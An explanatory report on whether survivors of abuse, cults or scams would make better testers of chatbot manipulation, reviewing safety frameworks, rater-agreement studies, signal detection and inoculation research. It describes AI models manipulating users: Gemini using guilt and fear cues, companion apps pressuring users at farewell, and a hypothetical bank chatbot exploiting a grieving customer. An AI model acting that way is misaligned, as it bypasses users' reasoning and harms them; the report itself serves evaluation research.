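# People Who Have Experienced Manipulation as Testers of Persuasive AI

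## The proposal and what it assumes

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can change what people believe and do. Much of that influence comes from facts and arguments, but it becomes manipulation when it uses guilt, flattery, fear or false urgency to bypass a person's reasoning. Developers have begun to test their models for manipulation. The tests need people who can judge whether a message is manipulative and people who can get a model to produce such messages. One proposal is to give both jobs to survivors, meaning people who have lived through a coercive relationship, a cult or a scam and have since recognised it as such. The hope is that survivors would do this work better than the people who usually do it.

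### How developers test, and who does the testing

Rating, or labelling, means that a person reads a model's output and records a judgement, such as "manipulative" or "not manipulative". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its faults. The name comes from military war games in which a red team played the enemy against its own side's plans, and cybersecurity firms later adopted it for simulated break-ins (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*). To attack a language model, the red-teamer writes a prompt, or keeps up a conversation over many turns, and watches for the point where the model misbehaves.

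Developers often combine red-teamers' prompts and raters' labels into datasets, which they use to test later models and train safer ones. Both uses depend heavily on what the raters noticed. In HH-RLHF, a 2022 dataset containing about 38,000 human comparisons of outputs, harm is more or less whatever the raters judged to be harmful. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reality Check* that evaluators testing at scale often use a language model to do the labelling. If the human raters never noticed some kind of manipulation, an LLM judge trained or checked against their labels will probably miss it too.

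Company staff, outside specialists, contract annotators and crowd-workers (people who do small paid tasks through a website) do most of this work. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, describes red-teaming by employees and outsiders, and in-depth testing with external experts on subjects its usage policy covers. People who have suffered the harm being tested for are mostly missing. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, who interviewed 22 practitioners, write that affected communities are often left out of safety testing or included only as tokens, and that red-teaming has no clear mechanism for involving them. Schwartz and colleagues want evaluators to involve members of the public directly, partly because outsiders can reveal harms the developer did not anticipate.

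Both papers argue for including such people, but neither measures whether they find more once they are included. The proposal about survivors depends on the answer.

### What regulators and developers now require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (10 July 2025) offers companies one voluntary way to meet their duties on general-purpose AI (GPAI) under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter concerns providers of the most advanced models, according to the drafting chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Signatories must always assess four risks, which CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, summarises as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Commission describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised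 targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It singles out long exchanges, and influence that people do not notice or could not reasonably detect.

The Code also lists indicative qualifications for the people who run the tests: a PhD or an equivalent research record, a published evaluation method, or three years of work in a relevant field. Lived experience, meaning first-hand knowledge of a harm from having undergone it, is not on the list. Since the list is only indicative, a company could still put survivors on a team. But a panel made up only of survivors would have trouble qualifying as an outside evaluator, because outside evaluators must have technical skill and experience in testing models. Other provisions give a developer that takes them seriously a reason to care who its red-teamers and raters are. Signatories must probe a model at least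 as hard as a realistic misuser would, and they should guard against bias when humans do the labelling, for instance by reporting how far the annotators agree.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has gone furthest in writing down a threshold. It added harmful manipulation to its safety framework on 22 September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), published on 17 April 2026, a model reaches the threshold when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, over the course of interactions with it, to the point where severe harm becomes more likely. The company calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change considerably. Google DeepMind (2026) says it wants to be sure that nobody can use AI for harmful manipulation as the technology enters everyday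 life.

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a separate danger until version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, which named three other areas instead. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by other means, including its published rules for model behaviour, a restriction on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) found this reasonable, on the grounds that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and vaguer than, say, help with a biological weapon. The blogger thezvi was unconvinced, arguing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society may have to do part of the work of defence, but that this does not relieve OpenAI of responsibility.

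OpenAI has since brought harmful manipulation back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy Californian and European rules. The framework was public by 10 June 2026, when *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) compared it with other companies' policies. OpenAI sets three tiers of severity each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, and writes that monitoring after release may suit manipulation better than tests beforehand. This is hard to reconcile with a Code under which signatories evaluate their models for each of the listed risks.

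Anthropic addresses manipulation in two documents. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, has no threshold for manipulating users. It mentions manipulation only as something a developer should gather evidence against when arguing that its models will not commit sabotage. The company's Frontier Compliance Framework, first published in December 2025, does cover harmful manipulation and sorts capabilities into tiers, according to an overview that Anthropic updated on 23 July 2026. When Anthropic tested its model Mythos 5.1 on running an influence campaign, a variant without the usual refusals scored in the range the company associates with Tier 2. But the test seems to have reached its ceiling, and it relied on simulation.

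These frameworks mostly concern campaigns aimed at many people, such as efforts to sway elections or public opinion. Survivors know what it is like when one person or group manipulates them over a long time. The frameworks overlap with that experience where the Commission mentions long exchanges and undetectable influence, and where Google DeepMind mentions change over the course of interactions. The case for using survivors as testers is therefore stronger for chatbots that individuals confide in than for mass influence operations.

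### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any attempt to change what someone believes or does, and "rational persuasion" for the kind that relies on reasons. For simplicity, this report uses "persuasion" only for influence by reasons and evidence, and contrasts it with manipulation. Suppose a woman asks her bank's chatbot whether to move her savings into a fund that the bank sells.

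- **Persuasion** gives her reasons and evidence and leaves her free to weigh them. The chatbot sets the fund's fees and past losses beside those of her savings account, discloses the bank's commission, and argues that the fund will probably do better over twenty years.
- **Manipulation** bypasses or weakens her reasoning. She mentioned earlier that her mother died poor, and each time she asks about the fees the chatbot brings up her mother again. Nothing it writes has to be false.
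- **Deception** plants a false belief. The chatbot writes that the state guarantees the fund against losses, and the state does not. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation.
- **Coercion** takes options away. The chatbot threatens to freeze her account unless she moves the money. She can reason perfectly well about her position, which has simply become worse.

The manipulation case is the hardest for a rater to judge. A fact-checker can catch the false guarantee, and hardly anyone would overlook the threat. But the remarks about her mother are recognizable as manipulation by their timing, and a rater who saw only one of them might mistake it for sympathy. The proposal assumes that survivors are good at noticing this kind of pattern.

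Coercive control is a sustained pattern of isolation, monitoring, threats and degradation by which one person dominates another. It depends partly on the power to carry out threats, which a chatbot in an ordinary conversation usually lacks. Some of what survivors of abusive relationships know best may therefore have no counterpart in a model's output.

### Four claims in one

The claim that survivors would make better testers combines four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

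1. Survivors notice manipulation that ordinary raters miss.
2. They raise no more false alarms, meaning that they do not label more harmless messages as manipulative.
3. They can provoke manipulative behaviour in tests that other red-teamers fail to provoke.
4. They can explain what they see well enough for other people to learn to see it.

Noticing more manipulation is worth little without some limit on false alarms, since a rater who calls every message manipulative will never miss a manipulative one. If survivors notice more but also flag more harmless messages, a developer could still use them for a first screening and have someone else check the messages they flag. The second check would cost money, and this result would be much weaker than the one promised in the proposal.

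Provoking manipulation from a model takes a different skill from recognizing it. A tester can play the target, writing as a lonely or frightened person would, to see whether the model exploits that vulnerability. Survivors may remember which admissions led to pressure. A tester can also play the manipulator and ask the model for help with a scheme. Survivors know how such schemes unfold, though only from the target's side. Someone could be good at either role and still be mediocre at rating finished transcripts.

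The claim that survivors can explain what they notice gets the least attention and may have the most practical value. Models produce far more text than any panel of survivors could read. If survivors can turn what they notice into guidelines, or into labelled examples with reasons, a small group could improve the work of many ordinary raters and of the LLM judges that developers check against those raters. If they sense that something is off but cannot explain it, the benefit is limited to the messages they read themselves.

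All four rest on the assumption that the experience taught survivors something that carries over to a chatbot. One reason to doubt this is that manipulation once worked on them, though they may have been unlucky in whom they met, and those who later worked out what happened have had a lesson that other people have not. But the lesson could also have been a general distrust of warm or insistent people, which would look like skill if only the manipulative messages they caught were counted. They also learned it from a partner, a congregation or a caller, with tone and history to go on, whereas a rater gets a page of text.

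### Three kinds of experience

The term "survivor" covers people whose experiences have little in common except that they were manipulated. A scam can take one twenty-minute call from a supposed bank employee, or months if the fraudster poses as a lover. The fraudster starts out as a stranger, and any closeness that develops is part of the fraud. Victims tend to discover the fraud abruptly, when the money is gone, the website no longer loads, or a real bank employee calls. After that, they seldom have much doubt about what happened, and they can reread the messages knowing that every one served the fraud.

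A coercive relationship typically lasts for years and involves the person closest to the victim, often with a shared home, shared money and children. Each incident may have had an innocent explanation at the time. Victims tend to recognise the coercion slowly, sometimes only after the relationship has ended and a friend or counsellor has named it. The partner may never agree that it was coercion, and there is no missing sum of money to prove it.

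In a cult, the pressure comes from a whole group. Most members believe what they pass on and are under the same pressure themselves, so many of the manipulators are sincere. Membership can last for decades, and some people are born into it. To recognize the manipulation, a member may have to give up their worldview and most of their friends at once. Former members can keep reinterpreting their experience long after they leave.

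These differences affect which tests each group might suit. Scam victims found out for certain that particular messages were deceptive, so their experience is close to a rater's task of judging a single output. People who left abusive partners or cults know more about patterns that no single message would reveal, and that knowledge fits long conversations with a companion chatbot better than the short exchanges many tests use. The groups also overlap, since a months-long romance scam has much in common with a coercive relationship. All three groups include only people who recognised what had happened to them, so any skill found among survivors may be part of what got them out rather than a result of the experience.

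Nobody appears to have published a study that gives survivors and ordinary raters the same AI outputs and compares how they do. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from research on lie detection, people who are victimised again by someone new, scam detection, and red-teaming for other harms. A direct comparison would be feasible, but researchers would need to ask both groups about their past. Companies hire ordinary raters without regard to life history, and scams and abusive relationships are common enough that some of these raters will be survivors too. If researchers don't identify them, the measured difference between the groups will be smaller than the real one.

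## What counts as manipulation, and how far raters agree

To test whether survivors detect manipulation better than ordinary raters, researchers first need to settle which messages are manipulative. They score raters against a set of answers called the ground truth, which can come from the instructions a model received, from expert labels, or from the message's effect on its reader. Each source identifies somewhat different messages as manipulative, so a survivor could score well by one standard and poorly by another.

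### Instructions, expert labels and effects

The easiest way to get examples of manipulation is to instruct a language model to write them. In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had three language models write conversations between a chatbot and a user. Some prompts named a tactic, such as guilt-tripping or gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement). Others asked only for a persuasive chatbot or a helpful one. Seven paid raters judged 84% of the conversations to be manipulative when the prompt named a tactic, 75% when it asked for a persuasive chatbot and 10% when it asked for a helpful one.

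If a conversation counts as manipulative only when the model was told to manipulate, the raters were wrong about three quarters of the "persuasive" conversations. It seems more likely that the models manipulated without being asked. The raters may also have been right about the 16% of conversations in which a model was told to manipulate and they saw no manipulation, since the model may have failed to follow the instruction. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) reports a trial with 233 people in which one AI agent had a hidden manipulative aim and another had a hidden aim plus a set of established psychological tactics. The agent without the tactics could sway people's decisions just as well, which suggests that explicit tactics may add little.

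Experts can judge what a model wrote. Specialists in AI safety, psychology and ethics labelled the manipulation in *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025), a set of 401 test items, and agreed fairly well. But experts read the same transcript as everyone else, and it may not show whether a remark like the bank chatbot's about the customer's mother is sympathy or pressure. Experts also tend to work from a list of known tactics and may miss a tactic that isn't on it.

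The effect on the reader is closest to what lawmakers care about. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. But the same message may have no effect on one reader and cost another their savings. A ground truth based on effects would also exclude failed manipulation and could include successful honest arguments. Akbulut and colleagues therefore count interference with a person's reasoning as a harm in itself, even if it fails, and count any damaging change in belief or behaviour separately.

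Researchers cannot ethically expose people to seriously harmful manipulation to test a chatbot, so *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to play the user in conversations with 13 other models. The more manipulative a model's behaviour, the less the simulated user stuck to its own judgement, with a correlation of −0.89. But GPT-4o also judged how manipulative the models were, so the correlation may partly reflect how GPT-4o classifies manipulation. The scoring also included the models' hidden reasoning, which a real user would never see.

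### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues measured both how Gemini 3 Pro behaved and how it affected people. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the experiment, they rated their support for a policy, split an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted for at least five exchanges with the model, which argued for one side without revealing that goal. For half of these people, the researchers had told the model to use particular manipulative cues, which are recognisable signs of manipulation. For the other half, they specified no cues and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. Afterwards everyone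 gave an opinion again and had a chance to act on it, such as by signing a petition or staking part of a bonus payment. The funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers debriefed everyone at the end.

The study tracked eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- othering and maligning, which means pinning bad traits or blame on an out-group
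- raising doubts about the people and institutions around the user
- raising doubts about the user's own perception

The team used an LLM judge to search the model's responses for these cues only in the public policy experiments, because they hadn't checked the judge on other subjects. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when the model was given only the hidden goal. When simulated participants replaced real ones, the rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3%. Benchmarks that use simulated users, such as CogManip, may therefore overestimate how often a model would manipulate people.

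The share of participants who changed sides did not closely follow the cue rates. The table covers people who started on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

| Changed sides after | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, model told to use cues | 49% | 65% | 55% |
| Chat, model given only a hidden goal | 46% | 62% | 41% |
| Reading cards | 31% | 35% | 46% |

In public policy, the model used cues more than three times as often when told to, but it changed hardly any more minds. The difference in minds changed was not statistically significant there or in finance. In health the instruction did matter, and without it the model did no better than the cards. That comparison is a little odd, though, because the health cards looked like reviews from a focus group and were unusually convincing, while participants found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on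 health than on the other subjects.

One reason more cues did not reliably mean more influence is that a changed opinion counts the same whether guilt or a good argument changed it. The model could offer arguments in both conditions, and these may account for most of the influence. Some cues also seem to have backfired. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's view or act on it in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when the model maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the three most common cues, so a model that manipulated more often was partly using more of the cues that people resisted.

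These correlations are weak evidence about causes. The researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons, and revised them after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. A model might also appeal to guilt because the other person is already resisting.

In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded significantly differently from those in the UK or the US. Anyone who uses the effect on people as the ground truth for manipulation must therefore decide whose reactions count. Survivors' reactions may also differ from other people's.

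### What kappa and alpha measure

The cue rates depend on the accuracy of the LLM judge. Researchers check an LLM judge or a human rater by comparing its labels with another rater's. The simplest measure is the share of messages on which the two agree, but this overstates their reliability because it includes chance agreement. Two people who each call 90% of messages manipulative at random will agree on about 82% of them.

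Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fleiss' kappa does the same for larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement, and also works for rating scales and when some labels are missing:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For all of these agreement measures, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and above 0.80 is almost perfect.

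Suppose two raters label two sets of 100 messages. One set is mixed, and the other consists mostly of messages that look manipulative.

| | Mixed set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "manipulative" | 30 | 80 |
| Only rater A says "manipulative" | 10 | 10 |
| Only rater B says "manipulative" | 10 | 10 |
| Both say "harmless" | 50 | 0 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement (for kappa) | 52% | 82% |
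| Kappa | 0.58 | −0.11 |
| Alpha | 0.59 | −0.11 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

In the mixed set, each rater calls 40 of the 100 messages manipulative. By chance, both would say "manipulative" for 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of messages and "harmless" for 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so they would agree on 52%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58. In the lopsided set, the raters also agree on 80% of messages, but each calls 90 messages manipulative. They would agree on 82% by chance, so kappa falls below zero.

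Contro and colleagues ran into this problem, known as the paradox of high agreement and low alpha. About 80% of their conversations came from prompts that named a tactic. They therefore also report Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement is less distorted by lopsided sets. For emotional blackmail, their raters had an alpha of 0.24 but an AC1 of 0.76, so the two measures give very different impressions of how well the raters agreed.

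### How well LLM judges match people

Akbulut and colleagues first checked their judge on responses that clearly did or did not contain each cue. Two to five outside experts, university professors who study manipulation, deception or influence, had labelled these responses. The judge was 94.8% accurate. Of the responses it flagged, 92.8% contained the cue according to the experts, and it flagged 93.8% of all the responses that they said contained the cue.

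They then built a harder set from up to 100 responses per cue that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so it contained many borderline cases and no obvious negatives. The updated judge relabelled these responses, and two people labelled each one using written definitions and examples. The judge's accuracy against the human labels fell to 0.573.

Finally, experts labelled a small number of the hard cases. Their labels had an alpha of 0.15 with the judge's and −0.046 with laypeople's. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has captured a more stable, though conservative, picture of the cues. They may be right, but 0.15 is not far above chance, and a safer conclusion is that experts, laypeople and the judge agreed little on hard cases. Even that is uncertain, because the sample was small and alpha can be low among people who largely agree if most of the items look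 manipulative to them.

All of the team's hard cases were responses that the earlier judge had flagged, so the human raters never saw responses it had overlooked. A check of this kind therefore could not reveal whether survivors can see manipulation that LLM judges miss.

An LLM judge can agree with people more closely when the question is narrower. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI, six people and an LLM judge decided whether each of 90 responses contained one named fault. The judge agreed with the people (kappa 0.71) about as much as they agreed with each other.

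An LLM judge can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other and still make different mistakes. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. On a label with four options, the LLM judge's kappa with a human expert was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two experts. Yet where the two experts agreed, the judge gave the same answer only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four options into two raised this to 85.2%.

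Agreement between language models is even weaker evidence that their labels are right, because models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes. For *What People Choose Not to Say* (2026), a benchmark on how people manipulate information in conversation, two graduate students labelled 100 samples with a kappa of 0.782. Claude and GPT reached 0.851 with each other.

### Agreement among human raters

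*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known dataset of manipulative dialogue, contains 4,000 conversations from film scripts and none with chatbots. Seventeen students labelled them, three to each conversation, and their agreement on whether a conversation contained any manipulation was 0.596 (Fleiss' kappa). *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) used 220 group conversations from the reality show *Survivor*, with five students labelling each one, and reported a kappa of 0.429. Both teams trained their raters and preferred applicants with a background in psychology or linguistics.

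The film raters' higher kappa (0.596, against 0.429 for *Survivor*) may reflect their material rather than their skill. A film scene between two people is easier to follow than a group of contestants plotting against each other, and screenwriters usually want the audience to notice the manipulation. The two sets also differ in their share of manipulative conversations, which affects kappa. The *Survivor* raters found anger and shaming fairly easy to label, but had trouble with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. People who have survived abusive relationships may know these tactics well, though neither team recorded whether any of its raters had been in such a relationship.

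In the chatbot dataset ChatbotManip, raters agreed more on whether a conversation was manipulative in general (alpha 0.61) than on whether it used a particular tactic. Alpha for single tactics ranged from 0.59 for peer pressure down to 0.17 for negging (making people feel bad about themselves so that they comply). In one conversation that a model wrote as an example of negging, a team leader mentions that a meeting has drifted off its agenda. The chatbot recommends the paid version of the product and hints that without it the user is "not quite hitting your stride as a leader". Some people would call this manipulation and others ordinary sales talk.

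Raters for ChatbotManip also had to get a perfect score on a screening test, which asked them to match each tactic to its definition and label a sample conversation. This is sensible if the aim is consistent labels. In a study of survivors, however, it could exclude people whose idea of manipulation differs from the researchers', and they may be the ones with something to add.

Raters can agree almost perfectly when the question is narrow enough. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined only how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. Two raters labelled the replies, and their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 across apps. In five of the six apps, an average of 37.4% of replies contained emotional manipulation, such as pressure to respond, and the sixth app produced none. A farewell makes the task much easier because the user has just stated a wish, and the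 rater only needs to check whether the reply respects it.

People find it harder to agree on how much harm an attempt at influence could do than on whether the attempt is there at all. In *IMPACTeen* (Szczęsny, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026), 25 psychologists, teachers, parents, communication experts and young people of 18 or 19 labelled 1,021 texts about influence on teenagers. They agreed well on whether the target gave in (kappa 0.914, leaving out the many cases they found hard to assess). On a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, their agreement was 0.414 for whether influence was present and only 0.143 for how serious the consequences could be.

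In one of these texts, a mother tells her son that nobody will take him seriously in ripped jeans. A young rater saw a parent belittling her child, predicted low self-esteem and rated the possible consequences as significant. A communication expert thought the mother was trying to get her son to take more care of his appearance and rated the consequences as moderate. The expert added that the son was also using an influence tactic when he said that everyone wears such jeans.

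Published labels usually hide such differences. Wang and colleagues released one version of their dataset with majority labels and another with only the 2,915 conversations on which all three raters agreed, which left out more than a quarter. Khanna and colleagues used majority labels. Szczęsny and colleagues accepted a tactic if at least three of five raters chose it, and had a psychologist decide the texts without such a majority. The companion-app study dropped every reply on which its two raters disagreed. These are reasonable ways to get a clean dataset. But if a survivor on a panel of five notices manipulation that the other four miss, they will outvote her, and anyone who later tests survivors against the published labels will count her answer as a mistake.

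### Scoring survivors against an uncertain standard

Random mistakes in the ground truth make the difference between survivors and ordinary raters look smaller. Suppose survivors are right about 80% of messages and ordinary raters about 70%, but the expert labels are wrong, at random, for a quarter of them. Survivors will then score 0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 65%, and ordinary raters 60%. The measured difference is 5 percentage points instead of 10, which a small study could easily miss.

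Mistakes that follow a pattern are worse, because they can make a less accurate rater score higher than a more accurate one. Suppose 50 of 100 messages are manipulative, and the experts whose labels serve as the answer key miss ten of them, all of the same kind, such as a chatbot turning slightly cooler whenever the user mentions a friend. A survivor who labels every message correctly will score 90%, because those ten will count as false alarms. An ordinary rater who misses the same ten and labels the rest correctly will score 100%.

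Low agreement among experts means that no single set of expert labels can be treated as the truth on hard cases. It does not show that survivors are right whenever they disagree with experts, since survivors may simply be more suspicious.

A fairer test would begin with messages that are clearly manipulative or clearly harmless, where expert labels are reliable. If a group does badly on these, disputes about definitions can't explain why. For the hard cases, researchers could collect messages that survivors flag and experts do not, mix in messages that only ordinary raters flagged, and show them all to a new panel of experts. The panel would see the reasons for each flag but not which group gave them. If the experts change their minds more often after reading survivors' reasons than after reading ordinary raters' reasons, the survivors have probably noticed manipulation that the first experts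 missed.

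## How to tell better detection from greater suspicion

If survivors flag 80% of the manipulative messages in a test and ordinary raters flag 60%, the survivors may be better at telling manipulative messages from harmless ones, or they may flag more of everything. Signal detection theory can separate these explanations. According to Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation*, the theory came out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to judge whether a blip was a plane or static.

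### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

The hit rate H is the share of manipulative messages that the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless messages that the rater flags.

The theory assumes that every message makes the rater more or less suspicious. Manipulative messages arouse more suspicion on average, but the two kinds overlap, since a clumsy apology can look worse than a skilful guilt trip. The rater flags every message that arouses more suspicion than some threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms, even though the rater has not become any better at telling the messages apart. Two formulas separate ability from threshold:

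d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion to a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.842 and z(0.2) is −0.842. Sensitivity, or d', is the distance between the average suspicion that manipulative messages arouse and the average that harmless ones arouse. A rater who guesses has a d' of 0. Response bias, or c, is how far the rater's threshold for flagging a message lies above the midpoint between those averages, so it is positive for a rater who is reluctant to flag messages and negative for one who flags them readily.

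Ordinary raters with a 60% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate have a d' of 0.253 − (−0.842), or about 1.10, and a c of 0.29. The table compares them with two hypothetical groups of survivors, each of which catches 80% of the manipulative messages. The lower rows assume that 88 of 1,000 messages are manipulative, because Akbulut and colleagues' LLM judge found manipulative cues at a rate of 8.8% when the model had only a hidden goal.

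| | Ordinary raters | More suspicious survivors | Better survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| d' | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.68 |
| c | 0.29 | −0.29 | 0.00 |
| Manipulative messages flagged | 53 | 70 | 70 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 182 | 365 | 182 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 22% | 16% | 28% |

The more suspicious survivors have the same d' as ordinary raters, meaning they are no better at telling manipulative messages from harmless ones. They catch more manipulative messages only because they have a lower threshold for flagging, and a smaller share of their flags is correct. Even the survivors who can tell the messages apart more accurately are wrong about most of the messages they flag, because harmless messages are much more common. If 1% of messages were manipulative, about 4% of these survivors' flags would be correct.

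Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate is simpler than using the formulas, but it can make greater suspicion look like better detection. The difference is 40 percentage points for both the ordinary raters and the more suspicious survivors, which is consistent with their equal d' of 1.10. But a rater with the same d' who was very reluctant to report manipulation would have 20% hits and about 3% false alarms, a difference of only 17 points. If that rater became less reluctant, the difference would grow without any gain in ability.

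The formula for d' assumes that suspicion varies as much among harmless messages as among manipulative ones. If it doesn't, a change of threshold alone can change d'. Researchers can avoid this assumption by asking raters to score each message, say from 1 (certainly harmless) to 7 (certainly manipulative). They then treat each point on the scale as a possible threshold and plot the resulting hit rates against the false-alarm rates, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is roughly the chance that a rater finds a random manipulative message more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. If the assumption behind d' holds, a d' of 1.10 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.78, and 1.68 to about 0.88.

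### When a lower threshold is useful

In the example, the more suspicious survivors flag 200 more messages than ordinary raters do. Someone has to check all of these, and only 17 are manipulative. The extra checking is worthwhile if missing a manipulative message does more than about ten times as much harm as a false alarm. That could well be true in a first screening before a model's release, when a second reader checks every flag and a missed kind of manipulation could reach millions of users. It is less likely if the flags go straight into training data, because a model might then learn to avoid ordinary warmth.

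The second reader needs to be better than an ordinary rater. Suppose ordinary raters check the 435 messages the survivors flagged, with their usual hit and false-alarm rates and no tendency to make the same mistakes as the survivors. They will confirm 42 manipulative messages, fewer than the 53 they would have found by reading all 1,000 themselves, though they will also raise far fewer false alarms.

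A developer that only wants a lower threshold doesn't need survivors, because it can ask ordinary raters to flag anything that seems slightly off. If those raters have a d' of 1.10, they could also reach 80% hits and 40% false alarms. Survivors would add something only if their d' were higher than the ordinary raters', or if they were suspicious of different messages.

### Games that teach people to spot fake news

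Misinformation researchers have argued about this problem for several years. In the browser game Bad News, players spend about 15 minutes spreading fake news and learn six techniques, such as emotional language and impersonation. Go Viral! takes about five minutes and covers misinformation about COVID-19. Both games are based on inoculation, the idea that a weak dose of manipulation helps people resist stronger doses later. Early studies found that players trusted fake headlines less after a game, but some of these studies left the ratings of true headlines out of their main analysis or did not report them.

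*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five studies of inoculation games using ROC curves. The standardised gain in the ability to tell true news from fake was 0.17 for people who played one of the games and 0.09 for people who played Tetris or nothing, a difference that was not statistically significant. Response bias shifted significantly more among players (0.57) than in the control groups (0.16), which indicates that the games had mainly made people more likely to call any headline fake.

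In one of the experiments, participants rated how manipulative posts were, which is close to what a rater of AI outputs has to judge. Right after playing Go Viral!, players rated both true and false posts as more manipulative than before, but were no better at telling them apart.

Two apparent gains in discrimination were probably due to the headlines. Among 13,564 players of Bad News, AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91. But the true headlines were so obviously true that the game could hardly have made anyone doubt them, while the fake ones were ambiguous. In the Go Viral! experiment, players did better a week later, but so did people who had played Tetris, and the headlines in the later test seem to have been easier.

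Four teams of Canadian students got similar results when they repeated one of the experiments with 353 participants and more true tweets (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023, *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*). After participants played the game, their belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and their belief in true ones by 0.51, but their ability to tell the two apart did not change.

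A study of 1,002 people in India seemed to be an exception, with a moderate gain of 0.45 in discrimination. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and a second set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave the same headlines to 150 other Indian participants and swapped the two sets for about half of them. AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. But easier headlines can't fully explain the earlier gain, because the participants who saw the sets in the original order did not improve either.

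The most substantial reply is *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), co-written by one of the creators of Bad News. It reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more sceptical overall. Stafford finds this fairly convincing, but points out that all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. If the group's fake headlines had unrealistically clear signs of being fake, the flaw would affect every experiment. The larger analysis is a good reason to think inoculation can improve discrimination on the kind of headlines its developers use, but it is less clear whether the improvement extends to headlines other people choose.

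The games are only a loose analogy for survivors' experience, and years with a coercive partner could teach someone far more than a 15-minute game. But such a relationship may offer little practice at recognising harmless behaviour, just as Bad News offers little practice at recognising true news. Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the game does not improve discrimination between true and false news. They also cite experiments in which adding exercises with feedback helped slightly.

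Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to teach people about persuasion without making them suspicious of everything. They assigned 749 American adults to one of five conditions. The full briefing described 13 groups of persuasion strategies, gave people some practice spotting them, and reminded them that a persuasive claim isn't necessarily false. People had a 76% chance of rating a random true claim as more believable than a random false one with no briefing, and an 80% chance with the full briefing. The planned main measure, the difference between average ratings of true and false claims, did not improve significantly. But people believed true claims just as much as before, and the briefing helped more with unfamiliar claims.

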